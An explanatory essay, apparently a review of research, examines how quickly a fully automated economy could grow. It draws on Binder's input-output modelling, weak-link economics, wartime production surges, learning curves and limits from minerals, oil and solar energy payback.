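At current utilization, free labor would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61, so robots and computing hardly slow growth at the costs Binder estimates. If both cost ten times as much as Binder estimates, however, the economy would take just over two years to double, a bigger effect than Binder's later summary suggests.

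Part 1 holds production methods fixed, so robots do the work as people did it in 2017. It also assumes that the economy already has the best mix of industries for growth and reinvests all its output. Binder then relaxes some of these assumptions. If new buildings come into use six months late and equipment one month late, and mining needs twice as much capital, growth at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.59 a year, and the economy doubles in 14 months. If people also consume part of the output, as a standard economic model of saving predicts, growth falls to 0.32 a year and doubling takes 2.2 years.

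### How delays slow growth

An unfinished factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything. This matters little when the economy grows 3% a year. But if the economy doubles every year and a factory takes a year to build, the economy will be twice as large when the factory opens as it was when construction began.

Suppose that each unit of capital produces *k* units of new capital a year, but new capital starts work only after a delay of *T* years. The capital that starts work today dates from *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*gT*). The growth rate is therefore:

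$$g = k e^{-gT}$$

Since *g* appears on both sides of the equation, a given delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. The table shows the annual growth rate for two values of *k*.

| Delay | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Two years | 0.38 | 0.54 |

When *k* is 0.8, a half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 22. Delays also reduce the benefit of better factories. With a two-year delay, doubling factories' productivity raises the growth rate by only 44%.

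Binder counts the average delay as half the build time, because builders use materials throughout a project, from the start until just before it opens. A two-year delay corresponds to a four-year build, about what a leading-edge fab takes today. Even if everything took that long to build, an economy with a *k* of 0.8 could double in under two years.

Most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder assumes a six-month delay for buildings, which is equivalent to a one-year build, so Part 1 does not depend on record construction speeds.

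### Starting from today's economy

The US economy's mix of output is far from the best one for growth. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services but much less machinery and metal than rapid expansion would require. In Part 2, Binder keeps the 2017 production methods and calculates how quickly a planner could change the mix without lowering anyone's living standards. This part uses 71 broad sectors because the calculation would be too slow with 398.

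In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a low level of output. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and expanding them requires a lot of equipment. Binder treats their output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since all production needs energy.

The table shows how many years each doubling of energy output takes. In the first two cases, the planner reinvests everything beyond today's consumption.

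| Case | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Current utilization, no delay | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Emergency utilization, no delay | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Emergency utilization, half-year delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Emergency utilization, one-year delay, 30% of output reinvested | 6.7 | More than 3.3 |

The third case seems the most realistic, and Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second doubling takes about half as long because by then the economy has most of the heavy industry it needs.

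Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because most of them produce things people need, and many of the rest are homes, which are little use for building factories.

The first investors would not need to spend much. In a simpler version of the model, they build a separate economy that runs without people and reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% of GDP each year, about what the US now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. The doubling comes only about seven years later because the new economy grows mostly by reinvesting its own output.

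These times are counted from when machines can do all the work and investors are ready to pay for them. The emergency scenario also has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year, so robot makers would have to do about as well as in Epoch AI's more optimistic forecasts. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers early on, which would raise the price of physical goods. More people might even work in factories until there were enough robots.

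### Production methods for a world without workers

Today's factories are designed for workers who are expensive and need offices, parking and bathrooms. In Part 3, Binder lets production methods change but still rules out new inventions. This part goes back to an economy that has the best mix of industries and reinvests everything.

The best-supported speedup comes from removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Assuming building delays that Binder thinks advanced AI could achieve, this raises growth at emergency utilization from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and cuts the doubling time from about 12 months to 9.5.

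Other changes could raise growth further:

- AI could run average factories more like the best ones. The top tenth of plants in a typical industry get at least 50% more from their inputs than average, but Binder expects AI to close only about a third of the gap.
- Builders could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billion-fold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so almost all of the machine's useful life would come when it hardly mattered.
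- Factories could use more labor and less machinery, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of today's wages for the same work.

With all of these changes, growth reaches 1.28 to 1.41 a year, or a doubling every six months or so.

Binder also tries older production methods, taken from US tables going back to 1947. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers but less machinery per ton of steel, which would be a good trade if labor were almost free. When Binder chooses the best method from five years for each of 97 comparable products, and adds the changes above except the last, the growth rate reaches up to 1.84 a year. Overall, Binder estimates that growth could reach between 1 and 2 a year, doubling the economy every four to eight months.

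This range is much less certain than the results of Part 1. For the cheaper equipment, Binder used limits that the AI model Claude estimated from engineering principles, without data on how far real designs could go. The building delays exclude time spent on regulation, and Binder did not recalculate how resource depletion would affect the new methods. A doubling time of nine or ten months seems well supported for a mature automated economy that reinvests everything, but four months would require many uncertain changes to work at once.

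### Scarce inputs inside broad sectors

Input-output tables describe averages, so they can hide a shortage of one essential part. Binder's tables combine leading-edge chips with much simpler ones. The model's robot industry blends existing industries that make machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, so a shortage of precision reducers would not show up.

Grouping industries into broad sectors doesn't seem to inflate the growth estimates in general. With free labor, estimated US growth is 0.54 a year using tables with 45 sectors and 0.61 using tables with 398. But this comparison can't reveal shortages hidden in both sets of tables. One scarce tool with no substitute could hold back the whole economy, however little it cost, just as a lack of parts from Earth could hold back a lunar factory.

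This objection is strong for the first few doublings, when some industries would have to grow many times faster than they ever have. It weakens over time because manufacturers could expand the supply of the scarce part or redesign products to avoid it.

### Tasks that machines can't do

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed economic case for slow growth. It models production as a set of essential tasks and assumes that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing less of another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts, because output is limited by the tasks in shortest supply, which the paper calls "weak links".

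Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

If mental work makes up a third of GDP, automating all of it this way would raise output by less than a fifth. But the result is very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread. If AI continues the historical pattern for US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports 13% for the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30% by 2040, because the author expects automation sooner.

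The historical pattern is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, this minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with Binder's result for full automation. When machines take over every task in the computer-industry scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can speed up once machines do the vast majority of these tasks, but that this requirement delays the large gains. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that different views of weak links explain much of the gap between economists'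 and AI researchers' forecasts. Binder studies what happens after the last weak link is gone, whereas Jones and Tonetti mostly study how long it takes to remove the weak links.

Jones and Tonetti disagree more directly with Binder about what happens if people still do a few tasks. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would be 3.6 times as high if machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Most of the difference arises because Binder assumes that everyone whose work is automated moves into the remaining 5% of tasks, while the formula leaves those tasks as they were.

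Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also let labor move. If a fraction *f* of equally important tasks stays with people, their version multiplies output by:

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With *f* at 5% and σ at 0.3, output rises 72-fold. Setting σ to zero, so that tasks can't replace each other at all, gives Binder's 20-fold rise. Binder's assumption about substitution is therefore cautious, but he is optimistic about how easily people could change jobs. If the remaining work were rewiring old buildings, for example, former accountants would need training first.

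The doubling time also depends on which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples include caring for a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports. These may always need people, but steel mills and power plants could multiply even if they do. Rewiring buildings is a more serious example because factories need electricians too.

People might also keep some tasks, for example if AI were too unreliable to make important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu think leaving a quarter of tasks to people could plausibly prevent explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year. With σ at 0.3, output would rise about sevenfold, which is only 10% a year if the rise takes 20 years.

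Weak links are therefore a strong reason to doubt that rapid growth will start soon, especially since robots still fail at many ordinary physical tasks. Once machines can do nearly everything physical production requires, weak links give much less reason to expect slow growth.

### Does growth depend on a knife edge?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that models of explosive growth depend on a very precise assumption. In these models, output is proportional to capital raised to a power α. If α is exactly 1, doubling all the machines doubles output, and growth can continue at the same rate forever. Growth eventually fades if α is even slightly lower, and output becomes infinite on a particular date if it is slightly higher.

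Binder's calculation assumes that α is 1. A slightly lower value would matter for growth that lasts forever, but would make little difference over the first ten doublings. If α is 0.95, the growth rate is still 71% of its original value after capital has grown 1,000-fold. If α is 0.9, it is about half. A shortage of land, energy or minerals could push α much lower. At 0.7, the growth rate would halve by the time capital had grown tenfold.

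The essay also argues that research has diminishing returns, and that increasing returns in one city or industry may not carry over to the whole economy. Both are reasons to doubt that growth would keep accelerating, but they don't affect Binder's estimate, which assumes neither research nor increasing returns.

Erdil and Besiroglu include research in their calculation and find that growth would accelerate if α were above about 0.68, because new ideas would make up for the diminishing returns to capital. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts this because it expects the return to research to fall towards zero.

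Erdil and Besiroglu find that, even without new ideas, growth could exceed 30% a year if the economy saved a fifth of its output and an AI worker cost no more than about $15,000. That was their 2023 estimate of the cost of enough hardware and electricity to equal a human brain. The cost estimate leaves out robot bodies, and the growth result no longer holds at 2023 prices if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed. But their method is completely different from Binder's and also points to very fast growth.

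### Who would buy it all?

The Foundation for American Innovation also argues that production needs consumers. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, factories would make far more than people wanted, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty "ghost cities".

Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, or roughly the first decade after full automation. But many people could not afford the goods, especially if robots had taken their jobs, so demand would depend on how governments and owners shared the income.

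Governments might also want more factories for military reasons. Suppose two countries start with equal output and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all of it. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argued that this kind of competition makes it hard for countries to restrain growth. Consumption would slow growth but not stop it. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output still doubles every 20 months.

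Limited demand probably wouldn't stop the economy from growing tenfold. Beyond that, growth would depend more on what governments and owners wanted than on what factories could make.

Demand also affects measured GDP growth. GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it, so goods that become very cheap may end up with little weight. If physical goods made up a fifth of spending, doubling their output in a year while everything else stayed the same would raise GDP by only about 15%. Economists who forecast 10% GDP growth and engineers who forecast a yearly doubling of steel and electricity may therefore disagree less than it seems.

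### Slow adoption

New technology usually takes years to spread. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, and that a few years make little difference when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. People have also adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. But software spreads more easily than factory equipment, and a delay of a few years would be long if the economy's first doubling takes four or five years.

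A very slow transition could keep growth below the explosive threshold. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu note that a 10,000-fold increase in output spread over 80 years is about 12% growth a year. But they consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible transition. If the same increase took 35 years, growth would average 30% a year. Most of the growth would also come near the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

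Erdil and Besiroglu count slow automation, regulation, and shortages of inputs such as land and energy among the better objections to the prediction of explosive growth, but they think each is unlikely to prevent it. They consider disappointing returns to research even less likely to do so. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. That estimate includes the possibility that AI never becomes able to do most human work, so it would presumably be higher if we assume AI will.

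## What do wartime production and learning curves show about fast growth?

In wartime, some industries have doubled their output in five to eight months, but they drew on workers, machines and materials from the rest of the economy. Whole economies have never grown nearly that fast. Manufacturing gets cheaper with experience, which could make each doubling of an automated economy faster than the last. The effect may be modest, because much of the wartime saving came from using less labor, and an automated economy would already have plenty of labor.

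### Surges in production

Epoch AI looked for cases where a sudden rise in demand forced manufacturers to make far more of a product. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand rose. The last column gives the doubling time at the later rate.

| Product | Before | After | Doubling time after, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 |
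| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 5 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 16 |

Epoch AI finds that in the cases it considers most comparable to robots, a demand shock raised the factor by which production grew each year 1.4- to 2.2-fold. It then supposes that humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, doubling every nine months, and that demand suddenly surges. With a wartime acceleration, production would reach 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. Based on its count of factories and gears, Epoch AI considers only 5–10 million plausible. The lower forecast is probably better, because a multiplier based on fighter plane production doesn't account for how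 many gears a robot needs.

The speed of expansion also depends on the product. Small workshops without proper factories began making FPV drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, and production passed 2 million a year. The US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with massive government investment.

### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the most famous example of wartime mass production, and it started badly. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and finished its first B-24 bomber there in September 1942, according to the *Chronology* in a history of the plant. The plant built only 56 planes in 1942. Production rose from 37 planes in January 1943 to 146 in April, according to one version of the museum page *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, but in August the Army Air Forces confronted Ford about repeatedly missing schedules.

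The main problem was that Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the plane. Each change required slow, expensive work on the assembly line, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford also found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the B-24. Its engineers replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow.

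Those workers were hard to find and house. The plant had 22,435 employees by June 1942, and that August the state police evicted some who were camping nearby in crowded, unsanitary conditions. The first public dormitories opened only in February 1943. With so many young men in the armed forces, Ford hired more than 15,000 women, about 35% of the staff at the peak. It trained new employees in classrooms at the plant.

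In April 1944 Willow Run made 453 planes in 468 working hours, or about one an hour. Reaching that rate took three years from groundbreaking, about as long as the fastest leading-edge fabs take today. The government soon cut its orders from the plant because it needed the newer B-29, which other plants built.

Employment fell by a third between June 1943 and June 1944, even as production rose. Part of the labor had moved elsewhere, because Ford had agreed in April 1943 to shift some of the work to other manufacturers, so the gain in productivity was smaller than it appears.

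Willow Run was a new building, but many companies converted existing plants. The car industry made more than half of US aircraft engines during the war. But when Ford began making aircraft engines at its Rouge plant, its existing tools could meet only a tenth of the need. Converting car factories to make robots, as Todd suggests, might likewise save time on buildings and management but still require mostly new tools.

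### The Liberty ships

In September 1940, British shipbuilders came to the US to order sixty freighters to replace those that German submarines were sinking. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade* traces the Liberty ship, the standard American cargo ship of the war, to the British plans for these freighters. The yard at Richmond, California, worked so fast that it finished some ships before the yard itself was complete.

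US shipyards employed 168,000 people in June 1940, 556,000 in December 1941 and 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*. The workforce doubled about once a year for three and a half years. On the Gulf and Pacific coasts it grew more than 30-fold from January 1940, partly because companies built yards in places that had never had any.

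During 1944 the workforce shrank by 268,000, yet the yards delivered about 30% more tonnage of new naval ships than in 1943 and slightly more merchant ships. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes much of this gain to experience building the same kind of ship repeatedly. Yards that switched from Liberty ships to the newer Victory ships lost some of this advantage and sometimes had to lay off workers while they prepared for the change.

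### Whole economies

The value of annual US aircraft production rose about 70-fold between 1939 and 1944, or 2.3-fold a year. Total manufacturing output tripled between 1938 and 1943, growing about 25% a year and doubling in a little over three years. Some of that growth came from putting idle people and factories back to work, but Ilzetzki (2023) points out in *Learning by Necessity* that the US had reached nearly full employment by the time it entered the war in late 1941.

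Peacetime industrialization has been slower. South Korea's economy grew about 15% in 1973, its fastest year, and China's grew about 15% in 1984, its fastest year since reforms began in 1978. At that rate an economy would double in five years, but neither country sustained it for long. Western estimates put Soviet growth between 1928 and 1940 at about 5% a year, although heavy industry grew much faster.

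The first doubling in Binder's model of an automated economy takes four to five years, about as fast as growth in these countries' best years. The later doublings take one to two years each, which has no precedent in a whole economy.

The Soviet Union, South Korea and China industrialized by moving huge numbers of people from farms to factories, investing a large share of their output (more than 40% in China for much of this century), and copying machinery and methods from richer countries. Economists generally attribute most Soviet and South Korean growth to the extra workers and capital. The wartime US aircraft industry ran short of factories and machine tools first, then materials, and finally workers.

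Robots could remove the shortage of workers and make it worthwhile to invest a far larger share of output. The first fully automated economy would have no country ahead of it to copy, but Binder's estimate assumes only the kinds of factory that already exist.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of a plane fell as a plant built more of them. Economists now write Wright's law as:

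$$\text{cost} = a x^{-b}$$

Here *x* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, for example, the learning rate is 20%.

Todd applies this pattern to a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. At a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings would cut the cost to about $11,000:

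$$100{,}000 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 10{,}700$$

A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, or less than a dollar with maintenance and electricity. Todd also reports that learning rates range from 5% to 40% across industries. After ten doublings, the robot would still cost $60,000 at a 5% rate but $600 at 40%, and $600 is hard to believe for a machine with so many motors and gears.

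Todd counts doublings of yearly output, whereas Wright's law uses cumulative output. The two grow at the same rate if production has been rising steadily for a long time, but not if production jumps. Suppose manufacturers have made 20,000 robots in total and then start making 10 million a year. After one year, cumulative production has doubled nine times, and each robot costs about $13,500. If output then stays at 10 million a year, Todd's method predicts no further savings. Under Wright's law, the cost would keep falling, to about $6,400 after ten years.

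### Does experience cause the savings?

Costs usually fall as cumulative production rises, but this doesn't prove that making more of something makes it cheaper. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, and technology may improve for unrelated reasons. When production grows exponentially, it is very hard to separate the effect of experience from the passage of time. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared 62 technologies and found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than assuming a steady yearly decline.

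The Second World War is a better test because military needs largely determined how much the US produced, and production rose and fell instead of growing steadily. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives the example of a Ford armored car. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling.

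Lafond and colleagues gathered records of labor per unit for 152 products or plants (mostly in the aircraft industry), unit costs for 523 military products, and contract prices for branches of the War Department. They estimated how much of the decline in each measure came with experience and how much with time. The table gives the learning rates after allowing for time.

| Measure | Share of decline due to time | Learning rate from experience |
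|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit | 33% | 14% |
| Unit cost | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices | 54% | 7% |

Without the allowance for time, the learning rate for labor was 20%, the same as Wright's original figure. The later version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

If experience cut unit costs by only 4% per doubling, ten doublings would bring the price of Todd's robot down only to about $66,500. Other progress could lower it further but would take time, whereas a company can gain experience as fast as it can build robots. However, the wartime products included many familiar goods, and a new product such as a humanoid might have more room for improvement.

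These estimates are also uncertain. The contract-price result disappears when each branch has its own time trend, and "experience" here includes anything that tends to grow with cumulative production, such as research or investment in better machines.

Investment seems to have been especially important for the Liberty ships. An earlier study attributed the large fall in labor per ship to learning. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, added new records of investment in the yards and found that including them changed the estimated rate of learning. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson's results mean that extra capital accounted for most of the gain. Thompson also found that part of the gain came from building worse ships.

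Ilzetzki found another problem with ordinary learning curves in aircraft production. The government tended to give orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly, so high productivity led to more experience as well as the other way round. To get around this, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. If the military wanted more bombers, for example, a bomber plant's orders would rise whether or not the plant was improving.

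An extra 1% of demand raised productivity at the average plant by about a third of a percent. In the following year, the gain was 60–100% larger at plants that had already been working near capacity. These plants had the strongest reason to change, and Ilzetzki finds that they were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods and outsourced more work. Their improvement therefore came at least partly from pressure, not from practice alone.

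### Learning in chip and robot factories

Chipmakers learn a lot when they raise the yield of a new process, but much of that learning may not carry over to the next one. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study of memory chips by Irwin and Klenow, who found that experience with one generation helped with another in only two of seven cases. They also found that firms learned a great deal from foreign competitors. A rapid expansion of fabs could therefore spread know-how quickly within a generation, but each new process would still need its own test wafers.

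The evidence for robots is thin. Forethought cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that costs halve with each doubling of production, but notes that ARK does not provide the raw data. Epoch AI reports that Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of four-legged robots to less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges, with basic models at about $1,600. But this compares different robots from different companies, so it cannot show how much of the price difference comes from production experience.

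### How falling costs could speed up growth

If machines build more machines, cheaper machines also mean faster growth. A robot that takes half as much work and equipment to make can reproduce in half the time. In a Forethought research note, Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs in other industries. The last column converts their figures into learning rates.

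| Sector | Doublings to halve the cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% |

The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and Moore's law come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured the return to research rather than to production experience. The first four rows, from Nagy and colleagues, are more relevant. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

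In the simplest case, each doubling of the robot population takes less time than the last, by a percentage equal to the learning rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Without learning, a thousandfold increase takes ten years. With a learning rate of 20%, it takes about four and a half years, and by the end the population is doubling about every seven weeks. With the 4% rate for wartime unit costs, it takes about eight and a half years.

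Such curves can't continue indefinitely. Forethought extrapolates them to 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025. The final doubling takes a few hours in its middle estimate and less than a second in its most aggressive one. Well before doubling times became that short, the time needed to build factories would matter more than the cost of robots. Forethought also warns that any machine or building that didn't get cheaper could hold back the rest.

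A more immediate reason to expect less from learning is that the steepest wartime declines were in hours of labor, and labor would be very cheap from the start in a fully automated economy. In Binder's model, even free labor barely raises the growth rate. Faster growth would have to come mainly from using less machinery, floor space and material per unit of output. The Liberty yards saved labor partly by adding machinery, which would be counterproductive in an economy trying to multiply its machines.

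Construction may be another weak point, since every new factory and power plant needs it. *Where are my damn learning curves?* examines why building doesn't seem to get cheaper with experience, when learning curves appear so reliably elsewhere. This may partly be because doublings are rare in an old industry. The US has built more than 100 million homes since 1950, but it already had 45 million, so the cumulative total has doubled less than twice. A learning rate of 10% would have cut costs by only about 17% over that period. If construction grew as fast as the rest of an automated economy, the total would double that many times within a few years, and robots could build identical factories far more often than people do now.

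### What AI would change

AI could shorten several delays like those at Willow Run. It could redraw a bomber's parts and replan the assembly line after each design change much faster than Ford's engineers did. Once one robot learned to rivet, its maker could copy the skill to every other robot of the same type, without classrooms to train workers or dormitories to house them. Many of the improvements Ilzetzki describes came from better management, which AI could also provide.

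One commenter on Todd's essay suggests estimating the speed of a robot expansion by multiplying wartime rates by perhaps five to account for superintelligent AI. At that speed, Willow Run would have gone from groundbreaking to full production in about seven months. That is conceivable for a car or robot factory, since Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. But the fivefold speedup is a guess, and it is less plausible for products that need slow physical tests, such as leading-edge chips.

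Suppliers would also have to speed up. A reader of Todd's essay argues that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck, because a car plant depends on several layers of suppliers across a region, and a shortage of one part can stop production. AI could coordinate these suppliers better, but production would still have to wait for any part they could not make in time.

Wartime manufacturers also had a customer who cared far more about speed than cost. By March 1942, the War Production Board placed contracts based first on speed of delivery and no longer listed price among its criteria. A company building robots for profit would be more cautious unless a government or another large buyer guaranteed its sales.

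Wartime growth rates are most useful for judging how fast robot or chip production could expand while it is still a small part of industry. The US could build so many aircraft and tanks partly because its car factories had stopped making civilian cars. If every industry tried to double at once, none could expand by taking machines and materials from the others.

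## Would materials, energy or heat limit the growth?

Shortages of minerals and fuel would probably do little to slow a fully automated economy during its first few doublings. Energy matters more, because today's solar panels take a long time to produce as much energy as was used to make them. Much lighter panels could in principle remove that limit. Waste heat is harder to avoid, and could cap the size of an Earth-based economy after about seven doublings of energy use.

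### Poorer ores

Miners tend to use the best deposits first, so later tons of metal take more work. If ore contains half as much copper, a mine has to process twice as much rock, with about twice the equipment, for the same output. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today.

Nearly all the copper people have ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and machines would therefore mean mining about as much again. Binder estimates what this would do to copper mining:

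| Size of the economy | Copper content of the poorest ore in use | Equipment needed per ton of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Binder expects that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc will need two to three times as much equipment per ton, and mines for iron and most other ores about 1.5 times as much. This would lower the economy's maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Binder points out that the effect is small because mining is only about 1% of output.

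The estimate looks safe for iron, which a fast-growing economy would need most, because the richest iron ores contain only about twice as much metal as the poorest. It is less certain for copper. At today's rate of use, a tenfold expansion would take about 7 billion more tons, but estimates of the world's copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, come to 5–6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, the copper atoms are inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

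Manufacturers would have to switch to aluminum well before then. An aluminum wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Dysprosium, which helps strong motor magnets work at high temperatures, would be harder to replace in robots. To get enough of it, miners might have to extract 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths and throw most of them away.

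One commenter on Binder's analysis calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. The commenter accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but noted that electronics need gold. Electronics use only about 300 tons of gold a year, though, and people have mined about 200,000 tons, most of which is now jewelry, coins and bars. Silver is a bigger concern because industry uses more than half of the supply, including some for solar panels, although panels can use copper contacts instead.

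### Running out of oil

Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into building today's machines and structures. Doubling them would take 700 billion to a trillion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during the expansion. A fivefold expansion would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, so the oil would be nearly gone by the time the economy had grown fourfold. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size, and coal could support a much larger one.

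The commenter who asked about gold also objected that companies already make oil from coal and gas. Binder replied that the limit applied only to today's production methods, and that there were plenty of substitutes, such as hydrogen.

Binder expects climate change to limit fossil fuel use before supply does. If emissions grew in line with an economy that doubled every 18 months, and about half the emitted carbon dioxide stayed in the air, the atmospheric concentration would reach twice the preindustrial level after about five doublings, or seven to eight years.

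An economy that gave up fossil fuels would run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, this would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. It could be longer still because, as the same commenter pointed out, four hours of battery storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

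### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy that was used to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day. Its payback time is ten days. Even if all the energy from these panels went into making more of them, their number could grow by at most a tenth per day, which means doubling about once a week. In general, if the payback time is τ, the growth rate can't be higher than:

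$$g_{\max} = \frac{1}{\tau}$$

A similar rule applies to any industry whose output goes into its own equipment. In Part 4 of the series, Binder calculates that steel mills could replace themselves in under three weeks and machine-tool factories in about a month. Electricity generation also takes about a month with today's mix of fuels, but 1.6 years if all the power comes from today's solar panels. Relying only on those panels would limit growth to 0.64 a year.

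The needs of other industries lower the maximum growth rate of this solar-powered economy to 0.48 a year, a doubling every 17 months. With today's fuels, the economy in the same model can grow at 1.15 a year. Neither figure accounts for construction delays.

Better panels alone would not make the economy double in weeks. Even if energy were free and nothing else changed, the growth rate would reach only about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months. Machine tools and steel would then be the main limits.

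### Solar panels that last a year

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive outdoors for decades. An economy that doubles every few months would gain little from that durability, so Binder designed a solar power system to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimeter thick, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two even thinner layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well. Batteries store power for the night by turning iron ore into iron, then release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminum lines carry the electricity 1,000 kilometers.

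Building this system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt of average output. A watt produces 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.0864} \approx 10 \text{ days}$$

The payback time rises from about four days if factories use the power on the spot to 28 days if the power travels 3,000 kilometers.

This calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. An aluminum smelting cell, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy in the metal it has made equals the energy that went into the cell. This hardly matters if the cell runs for years. But when the economy doubles every few weeks, most cells are new and have produced little metal, so each ton has to account for more of the energy used to build them. Binder adds up this effect for 36 processes. If the economy grows at a rate *g* per day, the payback time in days becomes:

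$$\tau = 10.4 + 154g$$

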